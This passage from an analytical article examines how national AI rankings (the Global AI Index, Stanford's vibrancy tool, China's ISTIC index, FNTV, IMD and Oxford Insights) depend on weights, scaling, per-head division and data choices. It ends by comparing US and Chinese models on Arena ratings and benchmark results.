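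Campello and colleagues also argue that their own rankings are more robust than Tortoise's. Under free weights, Tortoise's published ranking had a median distance of about 0.25 from the simulated rankings, compared with about 0.1 for theirs. But they built their rankings by majority vote among those same simulations, so their rankings were bound to be close to the simulated ones, and the smaller distance doesn't show that they measure AI capacity any better.

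### Mousavizadeh's claim on newer scores

Mousavizadeh was talking about the 2019 edition, and the SMAA test used the 2023 one. ICTT lists all seven dimension scores for the top nine countries, so part of the test can be repeated for 2024. The 2023 weights reproduce the published totals to within two points, so Tortoise probably changed its weights little, if at all. The last column gives the result of equal weights, and free random weights would put these nine countries in the same order.

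| Country | Published total, 2024 | With the 2023 weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| China | 54 | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| Singapore | 32 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 29.4 | 39.1 |
| France | 28 | 27.3 | 36.1 |
| South Korea | 27 | 25.6 | 36.7 |
| Germany | 27 | 26.3 | 36.6 |
| Canada | 26 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Israel | 26 | 25.1 | 28.4 |

Mousavizadeh is right about the top two. In 2024 the United States scored higher than China on all seven dimensions, and the smallest margin was 17 points, on government strategy. The United States therefore dominates China, meaning that no choice of weights for the dimensions could put China ahead. China in turn dominates Singapore. Britain scored higher than China on talent and operating environment, but by Foster and colleagues' measure, it would draw level only if about 55% of the total weight moved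 to operating environment.

Her claim fails from third place down. Moving about 5% of the weight to operating environment would put Britain ahead of Singapore. With equal weights, Singapore, South Korea, Germany, France and Canada are within one point of each other, so their order means very little.

Equal weights lower Britain by three places on the 2023 data, but on the 2024 data they would raise it from fourth to third among these nine countries. Its 90 points on operating environment count for much more when that dimension has a seventh of the weight. So a finding that the published weights benefit a particular country may hold only for the edition tested.

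Weights do not always matter this much. In the three-part index of AI diffusion from the Indian institute NIPFP, the rankings under equal and statistical weights correlate above 0.99. The Global AI Index has more than twice as many dimensions, and the countries behind China differ more in their strengths than in their overall scores.

### Choices that random weights leave untouched

The SMAA test starts from finished dimension scores. Campello and colleagues explicitly accept Tortoise's other steps as appropriate, including how it chooses and scales indicators. They also leave the indicator weights within each dimension unchanged.

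One untested choice is how to combine scale (totals) with intensity (figures relative to population or the economy). Raconteur reports that scale makes up about 75% of the result and intensity 25%. In 2024 Singapore scored 100 on intensity but only 16 on scale, where Britain had 24 and China 57. In a simple weighted average of the two scores, Britain would pass Singapore if intensity counted for less than about 14%, and Singapore would pass China if intensity counted for more than about 38%. These thresholds are rough, and the second is probably too low, because at 25% the same average gives Singapore 37 points instead of the published 32. Still, China's second place is more sensitive to this choice than to any reasonable reweighting of the dimensions. The United States would stay ahead of China here too, because it scores higher on both scale and intensity.

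The data used to score each dimension add further uncertainty. Chatham House (2023), the British foreign policy institute, pointed out that more than a dozen of the index's indicators relied on LinkedIn, where people describe their own skills and some exaggerate. LinkedIn's membership is also uneven, which is a problem for Stanford's tool too. If this makes a country's talent score too low, every simulation repeats the error.

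About 4.5% of the data in the first edition was missing, and Mousavizadeh described four ways of filling the gaps. Tortoise entered a zero where the true value was probably zero, for example when a country had no recorded grandmasters on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Elsewhere it used an average, the previous year's value or an estimate from a statistical model. Testing the index with random weights cannot show whether filling the gaps differently would have changed the ranking.

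Changes of this kind may matter more than the weights. MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency, quoted 2023 totals of 61.5 for China and 50 for Singapore, and Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* gave Britain 42. A year later China had 54, Singapore 32 and Britain 30. Russia's score fell from 64.1 to 20 on infrastructure and from 91.3 to 41 on government strategy. With the 2023 weights applied to both years, Russia's total drops from 22.7 to 12.0, although its rank barely moved, from 30th of 62 countries to 31st of 83. A real decline that large within a year seems unlikely. The drop more likely reflects new indicators, revised data and the addition of 21 countries, which can shift the ends of a min-max scale.

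Mousavizadeh's statement that the values matter more than the weights may well be literally true, even below second place. But it offers little reassurance, because the values also depend on what Tortoise chose to count and how it scaled the results.

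## A Chinese state institute's index beside Stanford's

In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) gave the United States 78.44 points for AI innovation and China 60.49. Eight months earlier, Stanford had given the United States almost the same score, 78.60, but China only 36.95. The American lead is 17.95 points in ISTIC's index and 41.65 in Stanford's.

The two scores for the United States match by coincidence. One edition earlier, Stanford gave the country 70.06 and ISTIC gave it 77.97. The difference between the two scores for China is harder to explain, partly because ISTIC released few details of its method when it launched the index.

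### What the Chinese index covers

ISTIC compiles the Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University and presents it each summer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2026 edition covers 46 countries and, as 刘 reports, has five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. These contain 41 indicators in 15 groups.

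China ranked second on all five dimensions. If the United States ranked first on all five, no weighting of the dimensions could put China ahead, but 刘 does not name the leaders. China's ranks vary more across the 41 individual indicators. It placed in the top two on 23 of them and third or lower on the other 18.

Liu (2024), in *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year*, reported the scores for 2023, and The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* reported those for 2024. With the latest edition's scores, these make a three-year series.

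| Year of data | United States | China | Third place | US lead over China | China's lead over third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 37.9 (UK) | 22.02 | 14.8 |
| 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 36.6 (UK) | 19.96 | 21.4 |
| 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 40.0 | 17.95 | 20.5 |

### What could produce the difference

Neither 刘's article nor Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) gives the index's weights, scaling rule or data sources. Readers can still check some of the possible causes against the published numbers.

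| | Stanford, 2025 edition | ISTIC, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Year of data | 2024 | 2025 |
| Countries | 36 | 46 |
| Indicators in the score | 23, according to AI Spectrum India | 41 |
| Scaling | Min-max in the 2024 edition | Absent from the launch reports |
| Weights | Public for the 2024 edition | Absent from the launch reports |

Little of the 23.7-point disagreement between the indices comes from using data from different years. For 2024, which both indices cover, the gap was 19.96 points in ISTIC's index and 41.65 in Stanford's, so using the same year reduces the disagreement by only 2 points.

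The choice of indicators matters more, but it does not always favour China. ISTIC counts AI patents per head, while Stanford's 2024 edition counted total patents. China granted nearly three times as many as the United States in 2023, but it has about four times the population, so it granted fewer per head. If Stanford had counted patents per head instead, China would have lost its largest advantage and the American lead would have grown by 2 points or more.

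Both indices include open-source activity. In Stanford's 2024 edition, two GitHub indicators had a combined nominal weight of 6.1%. ISTIC's index has an indicator for open-source project activity, but 刘 does not say how ISTIC measures it. At the launch, ISTIC said Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of models other developers had derived from them. An indicator based on those figures would put China first.

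International cooperation, the one dimension with no counterpart in Stanford's 2024 edition, can hardly be the main reason for ISTIC's smaller gap. If each of ISTIC's five dimensions had a fifth of the weight and the other four showed Stanford's gap of 41.65 points, China would have to lead the United States by 77 points on international cooperation to bring the total gap down to 17.95. With the same weights, if the two countries were level on international cooperation, the average gap on the other four dimensions would be only 22.4 points.

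Fattorini and colleagues gave China 53.08 on Stanford's Innovation sub-index for 2023, which uses only the research and infrastructure pillars. That is very close to ISTIC's 52.7 for the same year. A Chinese score in the fifties is therefore not evidence of favouritism, since Stanford's index also produces one when six of its eight pillars are left out. The American lead was 26.1 points on that sub-index and 32.2 on the economy, and the published scores imply a lead of about 34 on the other five pillars combined. Changing the weights of these three groups cannot bring the gap below 26 points, so ISTIC's gap of 22 must come partly from different indicators, different scaling or different weights within the groups.

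### Clues to the scaling

Two details in 刘's article suggest that ISTIC does not simply put national totals on a min-max scale.

Britain's score for AI venture capital in ISTIC's index rose by nearly 35 points in 2025. If ISTIC scaled investment totals linearly, with the lowest country near zero, Britain would have needed at least about 35% of the leader's investment for that gain. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American AI investment in 2025 at $285.88 billion, so Britain would have needed about $100 billion. A narrower definition of venture capital would lower this sum, but hardly enough to make it believable. A logarithmic scale does not solve the problem either. If the top country had a thousand times as much investment as the bottom one, a gain of 35 points would still require British investment to grow elevenfold. ISTIC may instead divide investment by the size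 of the economy, or cap the scale well below the American total.

The other detail is that the gap between the two countries in data centres shrank by more than 10 points. Stanford HAI counts more than ten times as many data centres in the United States as in any other country. On a plain count, the United States would score 100 and China below 10, a gap of over 90 points. That gap could not have shrunk by more than 10 points, because it would have had to start above 100. ISTIC's Chinese term for the indicator, 数据中心保有率, describes a rate of some kind rather than a count, and the indicator may also rely on a different source.

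A cap or a similar transformation would raise the scores of countries far behind the leader, including China. This is probably one reason ISTIC's gap is smaller, but the size of the effect can't be estimated without the formula.

### Why the two gaps are not in the same unit

The value of a point depends on how each index is built, so a 20-point gap in ISTIC's index may represent a larger difference than a 30-point gap in Stanford's.

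If Stanford gave half of its total weight to new indicators on which the United States and China both scored 78.6, the United States would stay at 78.6 and China would rise from 36.95 to 57.8. These scores are close to ISTIC's for 2024. The gap would narrow only because the two countries tied on the new indicators, and China would not have gained on the United States in anything that Stanford measured before.

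A third country can serve as a common yardstick. Britain has a score in both indices, so one can calculate how far China has come along the distance from Britain to the United States:

position = (China − Britain) / (United States − Britain)

Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, leaves this position unchanged. The table also includes the British Global AI Index.

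| Index | Data | Britain | China | United States | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTIC | 2023 | 37.9 | 52.7 | 74.7 | 40% |
| Stanford, 2024 edition | 2023 | 27.21 | 40.17 | 70.06 | 30% |
| ISTIC | 2024 | 36.6 | 58.01 | 77.97 | 52% |
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 2024 | 16.64 | 36.95 | 78.60 | 33% |
| Global AI Index | 2024 edition | 30 | 54 | 100 | 34% |

ISTIC still places China closer to the United States than the others do, but the disagreement is smaller than the raw gaps suggest. For 2024, ISTIC scored China 21 points higher than Stanford did, but it also scored Britain 20 points higher. If ISTIC's scale were Stanford's compressed to fit the British and American scores, China would have scored about 50 instead of 58. By this estimate, 14 of the 22 points of disagreement over the gap between China and the United States in 2024 come from compression that also affects Britain,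 and 8 are specific to China.

The split is rough. Caps and logarithms compress a scale unevenly, and Britain is an unreliable benchmark because its score fell by more than 10 points between Stanford's two editions.

### Opposite trends

America's lead over China narrowed by about 2 points a year in ISTIC's index but grew from 29.9 to 41.7 points between editions of Stanford's. In ISTIC's index, both countries' scores rose over the two years, China's by 7.8 points and America's by 3.7. In Stanford's, the American score rose by 8.5 and the Chinese score fell by 3.2.

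Stanford changed its method over the same period, so the increase in its index cannot be read as a trend. The American and Chinese scores that Stanford recalculated for 2023 would show whether the revision caused the increase. The tool's year filter should show these scores, but press reports omit them. If the recalculated gap for 2023 is already about 42 points, the whole increase comes from the revision. If it is still about 30, the American lead grew on Stanford's chosen indicators.

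Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't resolve this. China's position in Stanford's index rose from 30% to 33% relative to Britain, but fell from 33% to 27% relative to India and from 40% to 32% relative to South Korea.

ISTIC's series looks cleaner, but it may have a similar weakness. The institute still quotes a gap of 22.02 for 2023, which matches the scores Liu reported in 2024, so it has apparently not recalculated that year. The three gaps are comparable if the formula and indicators have stayed the same, but if ISTIC changed them between editions, as most publishers do, the changes could explain part of the narrowing.

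刘 names four indicators on which the gap shrank by more than 10 points: data centres, patents per head, high-impact machine learning models and open-source activity. With equal weights on all 41 indicators, a 10-point change on each of the four would narrow the total gap by about 1 point. The total gap has narrowed by 4.1 points since 2023, so the rest must come from larger changes on these four or from gains on other indicators.

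ISTIC itself found that the gap in venture capital had widened. An index using the same data but giving more weight to investment and less to open-source projects could therefore show the United States pulling away. Both trends may accurately describe different sets of indicators.

### What the agreement on first place is worth

Two publishers in rival countries both rank the United States first, using different indicators and almost certainly different weights. Their agreement is better evidence than two rankings from the same team would be, but the two indices are not independent measurements.

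ISTIC scores some of the same subjects as Stanford, and if it uses the same databases, such as GitHub or Epoch AI's list of notable models, an omission in one database would affect both rankings. If each index had a 10% chance of putting the wrong country first and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. If half of that risk came from shared data, both would be wrong about 5% of the time.

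ISTIC's findings on computing power are more informative than this general agreement. According to 刘, Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at the institute, said that China still trailed the United States in AI computing capacity and in highly cited papers at leading conferences. A Chinese state institute probably has better information about domestic computing centres than Stanford can get from the voluntary Top500 list. It might have reasons to keep some capacity secret, but if it merely wanted to flatter China, it would be unlikely to announce this weakness.

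### Testing for home bias

A publisher could favour its own country, even unintentionally, through the indicators it picks, the weights it sets or the data it has available. One simple test is whether each publisher ranks its home country higher than foreign publishers do. These are the ranks from Stanford's and ISTIC's data for 2024 and the Global AI Index's 2024 edition.

| Country | Stanford (American) | ISTIC (Chinese) | Global AI Index (British) |
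|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 3 | 4 |

No publisher ranks its own country higher than both of the others do, and the Chinese institute, ISTIC, ranks Britain higher than the British index does. ISTIC's earlier rankings do not show favouritism towards China either. It has ranked the United States first in all seven years of its index and China second in only the last six, so China must have started third or lower. Stanford's 2024 edition, by contrast, ranked China first for 2017.

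The leading two countries are so far ahead that a moderate bias would change their scores but not their ranks. ISTIC gives China about 8 points more than the common compression can explain. Home bias would account for this, but so would a possible undercount of China in Stanford's sources. Outlook Business reports that Stanford's own team cautioned that its data might not capture the full scale of AI in China. The Global AI Index agrees closely with Stanford on China's position, but it also draws on LinkedIn and may have the same gaps, so the agreement does not establish that ISTIC is the outlier.

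Other Chinese rankings are of limited use because they measure governance. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes an index from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai that also puts the United States first and China second. In a Chinese Academy of Sciences index of 14 countries, the United States scored just above 70 and China 68.5. The article reporting this result was headlined *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, so the favourable treatment came from the headline writer.

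ISTIC's presentation of its results is open to a similar criticism. At the 2026 launch, its party secretary, Huang Qi, said that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, measured as a model's score on an "intelligence index" divided by the computing power used to train the model. Scores usually rise much more slowly than computing power, so this ratio favours smaller models. 刘's article does not indicate that the ratio is part of the index.

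It is also unclear whether a state institute would want China to score high or low. A high score reflects well on government policy, while a visible gap helps justify more spending on chips and basic research. Stanford's researchers could have equally mixed motives, as could anyone who advises a government on competing with a rival.

The most informative test would be for an outside team to apply ISTIC's weights to Stanford's data and Stanford's weights to ISTIC's data, using the same scaling for both. If China's higher score in ISTIC's index came from the weights, it would reflect a judgement about what matters, which readers could accept or reject. If it came from the data, the team would need to compare the underlying figures one by one to find out whether ISTIC overcounts China or Stanford undercounts it. Stanford has published the weights of its 2024 edition, so the main information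 still missing for 2023 is ISTIC's weights and its scores on each indicator.

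## Rankings per head and rankings of readiness

The United States comes first and China second in Stanford's default ranking, the Global AI Index and ISTIC's index. Other rankings differ, either because they divide by population or because they measure how well a country can use AI rather than how much of it the country produces. Luxembourg leads one of these and China leads another. The United States leads two more, with China seventh in one and eighth in the other.

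### Stanford's scores per head

In the per-head view of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool for 2023, Luxembourg scores 46.84, Singapore 43.72 and the United States 27.29. Fattorini and colleagues also name Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden as strong performers. They don't mention China, which has more than four times the population of the United States and so needs more than four times the US total on an indicator to match the US per head.

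Dividing by population therefore moves the United States out of first place but increases its advantage over China. These are the ratios for three indicators in 2023.

| Indicator | United States to China, totals | United States to China, per head |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | 8.7 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| Notable AI models | 4.1 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| AI patents granted | About 1 to 3 | About 1.4 to 1 |

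No country scores well across all the per-head indicators. Luxembourg ranks first per head with a score 23 points below the one that put the United States first on totals, probably because different small countries lead on different indicators. Luxembourg's lead over Singapore is fragile. If Singapore is 50 points ahead on some indicator, moving about 6% of the total weight to that indicator would reverse their order. Luxembourg's lead over the United States is safer. By Foster and colleagues' measure, reversing it would require moving at least 16% of the weight, even if all of it went to an indicator on which the United States scored 100 and Luxembourg 0.

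### Distortions for very small countries

Luxembourg has about 660,000 inhabitants, so a single event can greatly change its per-head figures. If one Luxembourg laboratory released one notable model in a year, the country would have 1.5 models per million people, compared with 0.18 per million for the 61 American models of 2023. Luxembourg would score 100 on this indicator and the United States about 12. If the laboratory released nothing the following year, Luxembourg would drop to 0, and the American score could rise steeply without any change in American output. The multi-year averages that Stanford's team planned would reduce these jumps.

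There is no reason to expect every count to grow with population. A law applies to everyone in a country, however many people live there. If an index divides the number of laws by population, one AI law in Luxembourg counts as much as about 500 in the United States. Fattorini and colleagues credit Luxembourg's first place partly to its policy and governance pillar. The number of AI laws passed is one of that pillar's three indicators, so part of Luxembourg's strength there may come only from dividing by population.

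Small states also benefit because the per-head comparison is uneven. Luxembourg is a single urban economy, but it is compared with an average of American cities, small towns and farmland. Suppose half of American private investment in 2023 went to the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 8 million people. That would be about $4,200 per resident, compared with a national average of $200. The Bay Area might well rank above Luxembourg per head, but the ranking includes only countries.

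Population is also a poor denominator for countries where many workers live across the border, such as Luxembourg. Commuters from France, Belgium and Germany add to its companies' output but not to its population.

Luxembourg does much worse in rankings that do not divide by population in this way. Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, reported that the country came 27th of 69 economies in a 2025 ranking of digital competitiveness, between Estonia and New Zealand. That ranking covers digital technology in general, so it does not contradict Luxembourg's first place in Stanford's per-head view, but it makes that first place harder to read as general leadership in AI.

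### Indicators that are already rates

Nine indicators, which together have about 25% of the weight in Stanford's 2023 score, do not grow with population. They are the AI hiring rate, AI skill penetration, the concentration of AI talent, net migration of AI skills, gender balance, the share of AI degree programmes taught in English, the tone of social media posts, internet speed and whether the country has a national strategy.

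Dividing such figures by population makes them meaningless. If people in Luxembourg and the United States have equally fast internet, dividing the speed by population makes Luxembourg's connection look 500 times as fast. Because Luxembourg is the smallest of the 36 countries, it could gain up to 25 points this way, more than half its total score.

An index builder who leaves the rates alone avoids this, but then a quarter of the score is the same in both views, and only the other three-quarters of the "per capita" score is divided by population. Fattorini and colleagues do not explain which treatment the tool applies. The builder could also drop the rates from both views, so that the two rankings differ only in whether they divide by population, but the index would then lose most of its information on talent.

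Even a correct rate depends on its denominator. The opinion piece in the trade publication Fierce Network that presents the FNTV index gives China 166 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The figure had been 567 until the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, adopted updated data on the Chinese workforce. This revision lowered China's robot density by 71% but would not have changed a count of its robots.

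### An index in which China leads and the United States is tenth

The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index covers 24 economies and rates each on six equally weighted layers: governance and execution, utilities, connectivity, AI and computing power, productive use of AI, and "operational sovereignty", meaning control over critical systems during a disruption. China scores 96.0, South Korea 94.2 and Sweden 92.5.

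The productive-use layer is new and sets this index apart from most others. Industrial automation makes up 30% of it, AI in core operations 25%, use in critical sectors such as power and health care 20%, links between office and factory systems 15%, and proven results 10%. Data centres add nothing to this layer's score, since they already count under AI and computing power. Office workers' use of AI assistants adds little, so the index doesn't measure how many citizens use AI.

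For robots, the index combines density, total stock and recent installations, so neither a small automated country nor a large one wins on a single figure. South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than seven times China's rate, but China operates about two million robots and installed 54% of all new ones worldwide in 2024. Combining the measures prevents extreme results, but like the Global AI Index's mixture of scale and intensity, it makes it unclear what the combined score measures.

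Fierce Network attributes America's tenth place to weaknesses in power supply, transmission and the execution of infrastructure projects. When it tested other weightings, the United States rose to third with more weight on AI and computing power, and fell to eleventh with more weight on physical infrastructure. The country stayed tenth under a geometric mean, which penalises weak spots.

Three of the six layers, which carry half the weight, cover government, utilities and connectivity. These matter for AI but also for almost any modern industry, which helps explain why Norway, at 88.5, is nearly level with the United States at 88.7 and France at 88.8. According to the article, small differences are not statistically significant, and readers should treat these three countries as a cluster.

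The warning should probably extend further, because parts of the index depend on structured judgements where no international statistics exist. Raising one of America's six layer scores by 10 points would add 1.7 points to its total and put it sixth, just ahead of Germany, while lowering one by 10 points would put it twelfth.

The index also removed the European Union from the ranking this year because the previous edition had ranked it alongside its own members. This correction was sensible, but it points to a weakness of totals. If the EU counted as one country, its totals would be far larger than any member's, even though Europe would have no more chips or engineers than before. Its per-head figures would be an average across its members.

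### IMD's ranking of digital and AI readiness

IMD, a Swiss business school, rebuilt its digital ranking around AI in 2026. Arturo Bris, director of the centre that compiles the ranking, had said in the *World Digital Competitiveness Ranking 2023* (2023) that it measured "no specific AI indicators".

IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2026) describes 88 criteria for 70 economies, in five factors: governance, technology and infrastructure, efficiency, workforce development, and values. Each factor has three sub-factors, and all 15 sub-factors have the same weight, about 6.7%, however many criteria they contain. Statistics make up two thirds of the result, and a survey of executives makes up the other third. Population and GDP appear only as background information, so economies earn no points directly for their size.

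The United States ranks first, Singapore second, the Netherlands third and China seventh, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026). ThaiPublica attributes the American result to very large investment, a strong technology sector and light regulation, and describes China's approach as state-led adoption and expansion. Singapore is the only economy in the top five on all five factors. The countries with the strongest technology tend to rank lower on governance, which limits how much technology alone can raise a country's rank in this index.

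The survey weakens comparisons between countries because executives rate conditions in their own country. A manager used to excellent services may judge a small fault more harshly than a manager elsewhere judges a large one. Statistical data also have gaps and errors, but a measure such as internet speed uses the same unit in every country.

Switzerland's result shows the difference between having good conditions for AI and using it. Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) reports that the country ranks ninth overall and first for its general regulatory framework, but 37th for AI laws passed and 28th for AI adoption. IMD sees the same pattern in many European countries, which are slow to put strong governance into practice.

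Swiss outlets disagree about how far the country fell. Netzwoche reports that it ranked third the year before, while Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026) reports that it fell from first. IMD's *Switzerland leads 69 nations in digital competitiveness* (2025) also ranks it first. Third is most likely the 2025 rank under the new method, because ThaiPublica reports that IMD recalculated the earlier scores. If so, the change of method accounts for two of the eight places Switzerland lost, and it fell the other six between the two years under the new method.

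### Readiness of governments and economies

Oxford Insights groups the 69 indicators of its Government AI Readiness Index into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which also covers its roles as buyer, regulator and promoter of AI in the wider economy.

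The United States ranks first again, helped by its private companies, research institutions and computing infrastructure. China is eighth, up from 23rd in 2024. Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to growing evidence of its strength, but the index's pillars and central question also changed that year. Without a 2024 rank recalculated under the new method, nobody can tell how much of the 15-place rise came from the change in method.

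They also think eighth place is too low for China. The country publishes little about government projects, outsiders have limited access to data on how it uses AI, and its technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms. They write that the gap with the United States is "almost certainly narrower than the rankings suggest" and that China may already lead in some fields.

However, much of their evidence concerns China's ability to produce AI. They cite the performance of its models, more than $140 billion in state investment in chips, and research output that in 2024 matched that of the United States, Britain and the EU combined. These are good reasons to rank China higher on capability, but they are less relevant to whether its government uses AI for the public's benefit. The index also considers whether governments uphold rights and freedoms, so a country could be among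 the strongest producers of AI and still deserve eighth place on this definition.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers more countries than Stanford's index and is less specific to AI. It has four dimensions, and Fattorini and colleagues say it measures readiness across the strategic areas that matter for adopting AI. Few of the 174 countries it covers produce notable models or attract much AI investment, so it probably has to rely on general statistics. Such an index can help a finance ministry find weaknesses in skills or infrastructure, but it can hardly show which of two leading countries has the better models.

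The OECD describes the OECD.AI Index as a framework for measuring national AI capabilities and tracking how governments carry out its AI Recommendation, a set of policy principles. The index combines indicators from the OECD's AI policy observatory with new ones. The OECD's summary does not mention a ranking of countries, and tracking progress does not require one, because a government can compare its results with its earlier results and its commitments.

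The positions of the two largest AI powers vary with what each index measures.

| Index | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 edition, default view | Activity, development and impact | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford, 2023 data, per head | The same, relative to population | 3 | Below 3 |
| FNTV, 2026 | AI in the productive economy and control over it | 10 | 1 |
| IMD, 2026 | Digital and AI readiness of economies | 1 | 7 |
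| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Ability of governments to use AI for the public | 1 | 8 |

The United States also leads two readiness rankings that give little or no direct credit for size, so its lead is not limited to rankings of totals. China's second place depends more on the weights. It falls when an index gives more weight to governance, trust or averages per person, and rises to first when industrial use and infrastructure count for more.

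### When totals are right and when per-head figures are

Totals suit questions about projects that require a minimum scale, such as training the most advanced models. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips. A country of 5 million people has 10,000 chips, and a country of 300 million has 300,000. The small country has twice as many per head, but only the large one can train the model. Totals also suit comparisons of military capacity, because an opponent faces all of a country's drones and cyber units, whatever its population.

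Totals can still overstate this kind of strength. If 100 companies share the 300,000 chips equally, none of them can train the model alone. A large population also uses computing power for everyday services, which leaves less for training or defence. For these questions, the best figure would be the computing power that a country can direct to one project, which may be much lower than its national total.

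Per-head figures suit questions about how far AI has spread and whether ordinary people benefit. AI has spread widely in a country with 50 million users if the population is 60 million, but not if it is a billion. But dividing just any AI statistic by population is not enough to answer these questions. The $200 of private investment per American in 2023 went to AI companies, and a resident who never uses AI got little from it directly. The share of people or firms that use AI would be a better measure, and the quality of public services that rely on AI would be better still.

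Readiness concerns a later stage. In the foreword to the Oxford Insights report, the company's chief executive distinguishes "model makers", the few countries able to build cutting-edge AI, from "model takers", which manage AI's effects on their societies and economies. A small country can be an excellent model taker without building any advanced models. A high readiness score also implies that the country will adopt AI faster or benefit more from it. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing today's scores with adoption several years later.

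### Why sensitivity tests cannot settle the choice

An auditor could add per-head scaling to a sensitivity analysis, alongside logarithms and different weights. For 2023, Luxembourg's rank interval would then run from first place to somewhere below tenth. Both ends can be correct, since one is its position relative to population and the other its position in absolute terms, but the wide interval would look like great uncertainty. An average of the two ranks would be as hard to interpret as an average of a country's GDP and its GDP per person.

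The same problem arises between indices with different purposes. Reversing the American lead over China in Stanford's 2025 edition would require moving at least 29% of the weight. China's lead over the United States in the FNTV index is nearly as secure. If the index's six layers run from 0 to 100, reversing China's 7.3-point overall lead would require moving at least 23% of the weight, because China's average of 96.0 means that it scores at least 76 on every layer and the United States can be at most 24 points ahead on any of them.

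Both results hold under large changes in weights, yet they rank the two countries in opposite order. Further robustness tests could show how firmly each result follows from its own indicators, but not whether a reader should care more about producing advanced AI or using it in factories. The choice between totals and per-head figures also depends on what the reader wants to know, and the reader has to decide that before any test of the ranking can help.

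## The United States and China on single measures

Comparing the United States and China on one measure at a time avoids weighting indicators against each other, but the size of a gap still depends on the scale used. Several "single" measures of AI models are also averages of many tests, so they depend on how those tests are weighted.

### What a 2.7% lead means

In April 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% and that the gap had "effectively closed". The percentage is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which is 2.7% of 1,464.

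The percentage means little because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction about who wins a vote, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,400 from every model would raise it to 61%. Only the difference between two ratings, *d*, has a fixed meaning:

chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

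A 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model in about 55.6% of comparisons, excluding ties.

Min-max scaling can make the same 39 points look large. If a composite index used the rating of each country's best model as an indicator, the United States would score 100, and China's score would depend on the lowest rating in the index.

| Rating of the lowest country's best model | China's score | American lead |
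|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.2 | 7.8 |
| 1,300 | 80.8 | 19.2 |
| 1,400 | 62.1 | 37.9 |
| 1,450 | 26.4 | 73.6 |

The American lead would shrink from huge to small if an index limited to countries with strong models were expanded to include many countries with weak ones.

The ratings have changed since the spring. The November figures below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The August figures also come from IT之家.

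| Period in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Votes for the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| 27 July–2 August | 1,509 | 1,496 | 13 | 52% |
| 16–22 November | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 | 56% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max narrowed the gap in the summer, and Google's Gemini 4 models widened it again. Some of the change came from the rating system. The November gap would have been 31 points if Qwen 3.8 Max had kept its August rating of 1,496 instead of falling to 1,484.

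### Harder tests and a wider gap

As IT之家 warns, Arena measures what users like, which is not the same as ability. Many everyday questions are easy for any strong model, so votes on them may depend mostly on style.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several harder benchmarks into one index. According to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), American companies held all of the index's top ten places in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, 18 more than the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, which was twelfth. On Arena, Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by only 15 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of votes between the two.

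In January the gap on that index was 4 points. Artificial Analysis has since raised the weight of non-public questions to 60% and given 55% to complex tasks that models carry out as agents (the two groups overlap). 虎嗅网 attributes the wider gap partly to the new weights. In the latest increase, the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. New models probably explain most of it. The earlier increase, from 4 to 12 points, could come from new models, new weights or both. Scoring January's models on the new version of the index would separate the two effects.

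The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Its published results are detailed enough to show how much such weights matter. The table averages these results within each domain.

| Domain | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 71% | 32% | 39 |
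| Software engineering | 2 | 79.5% | 59% | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 87.5% | 82% | 5.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2 |

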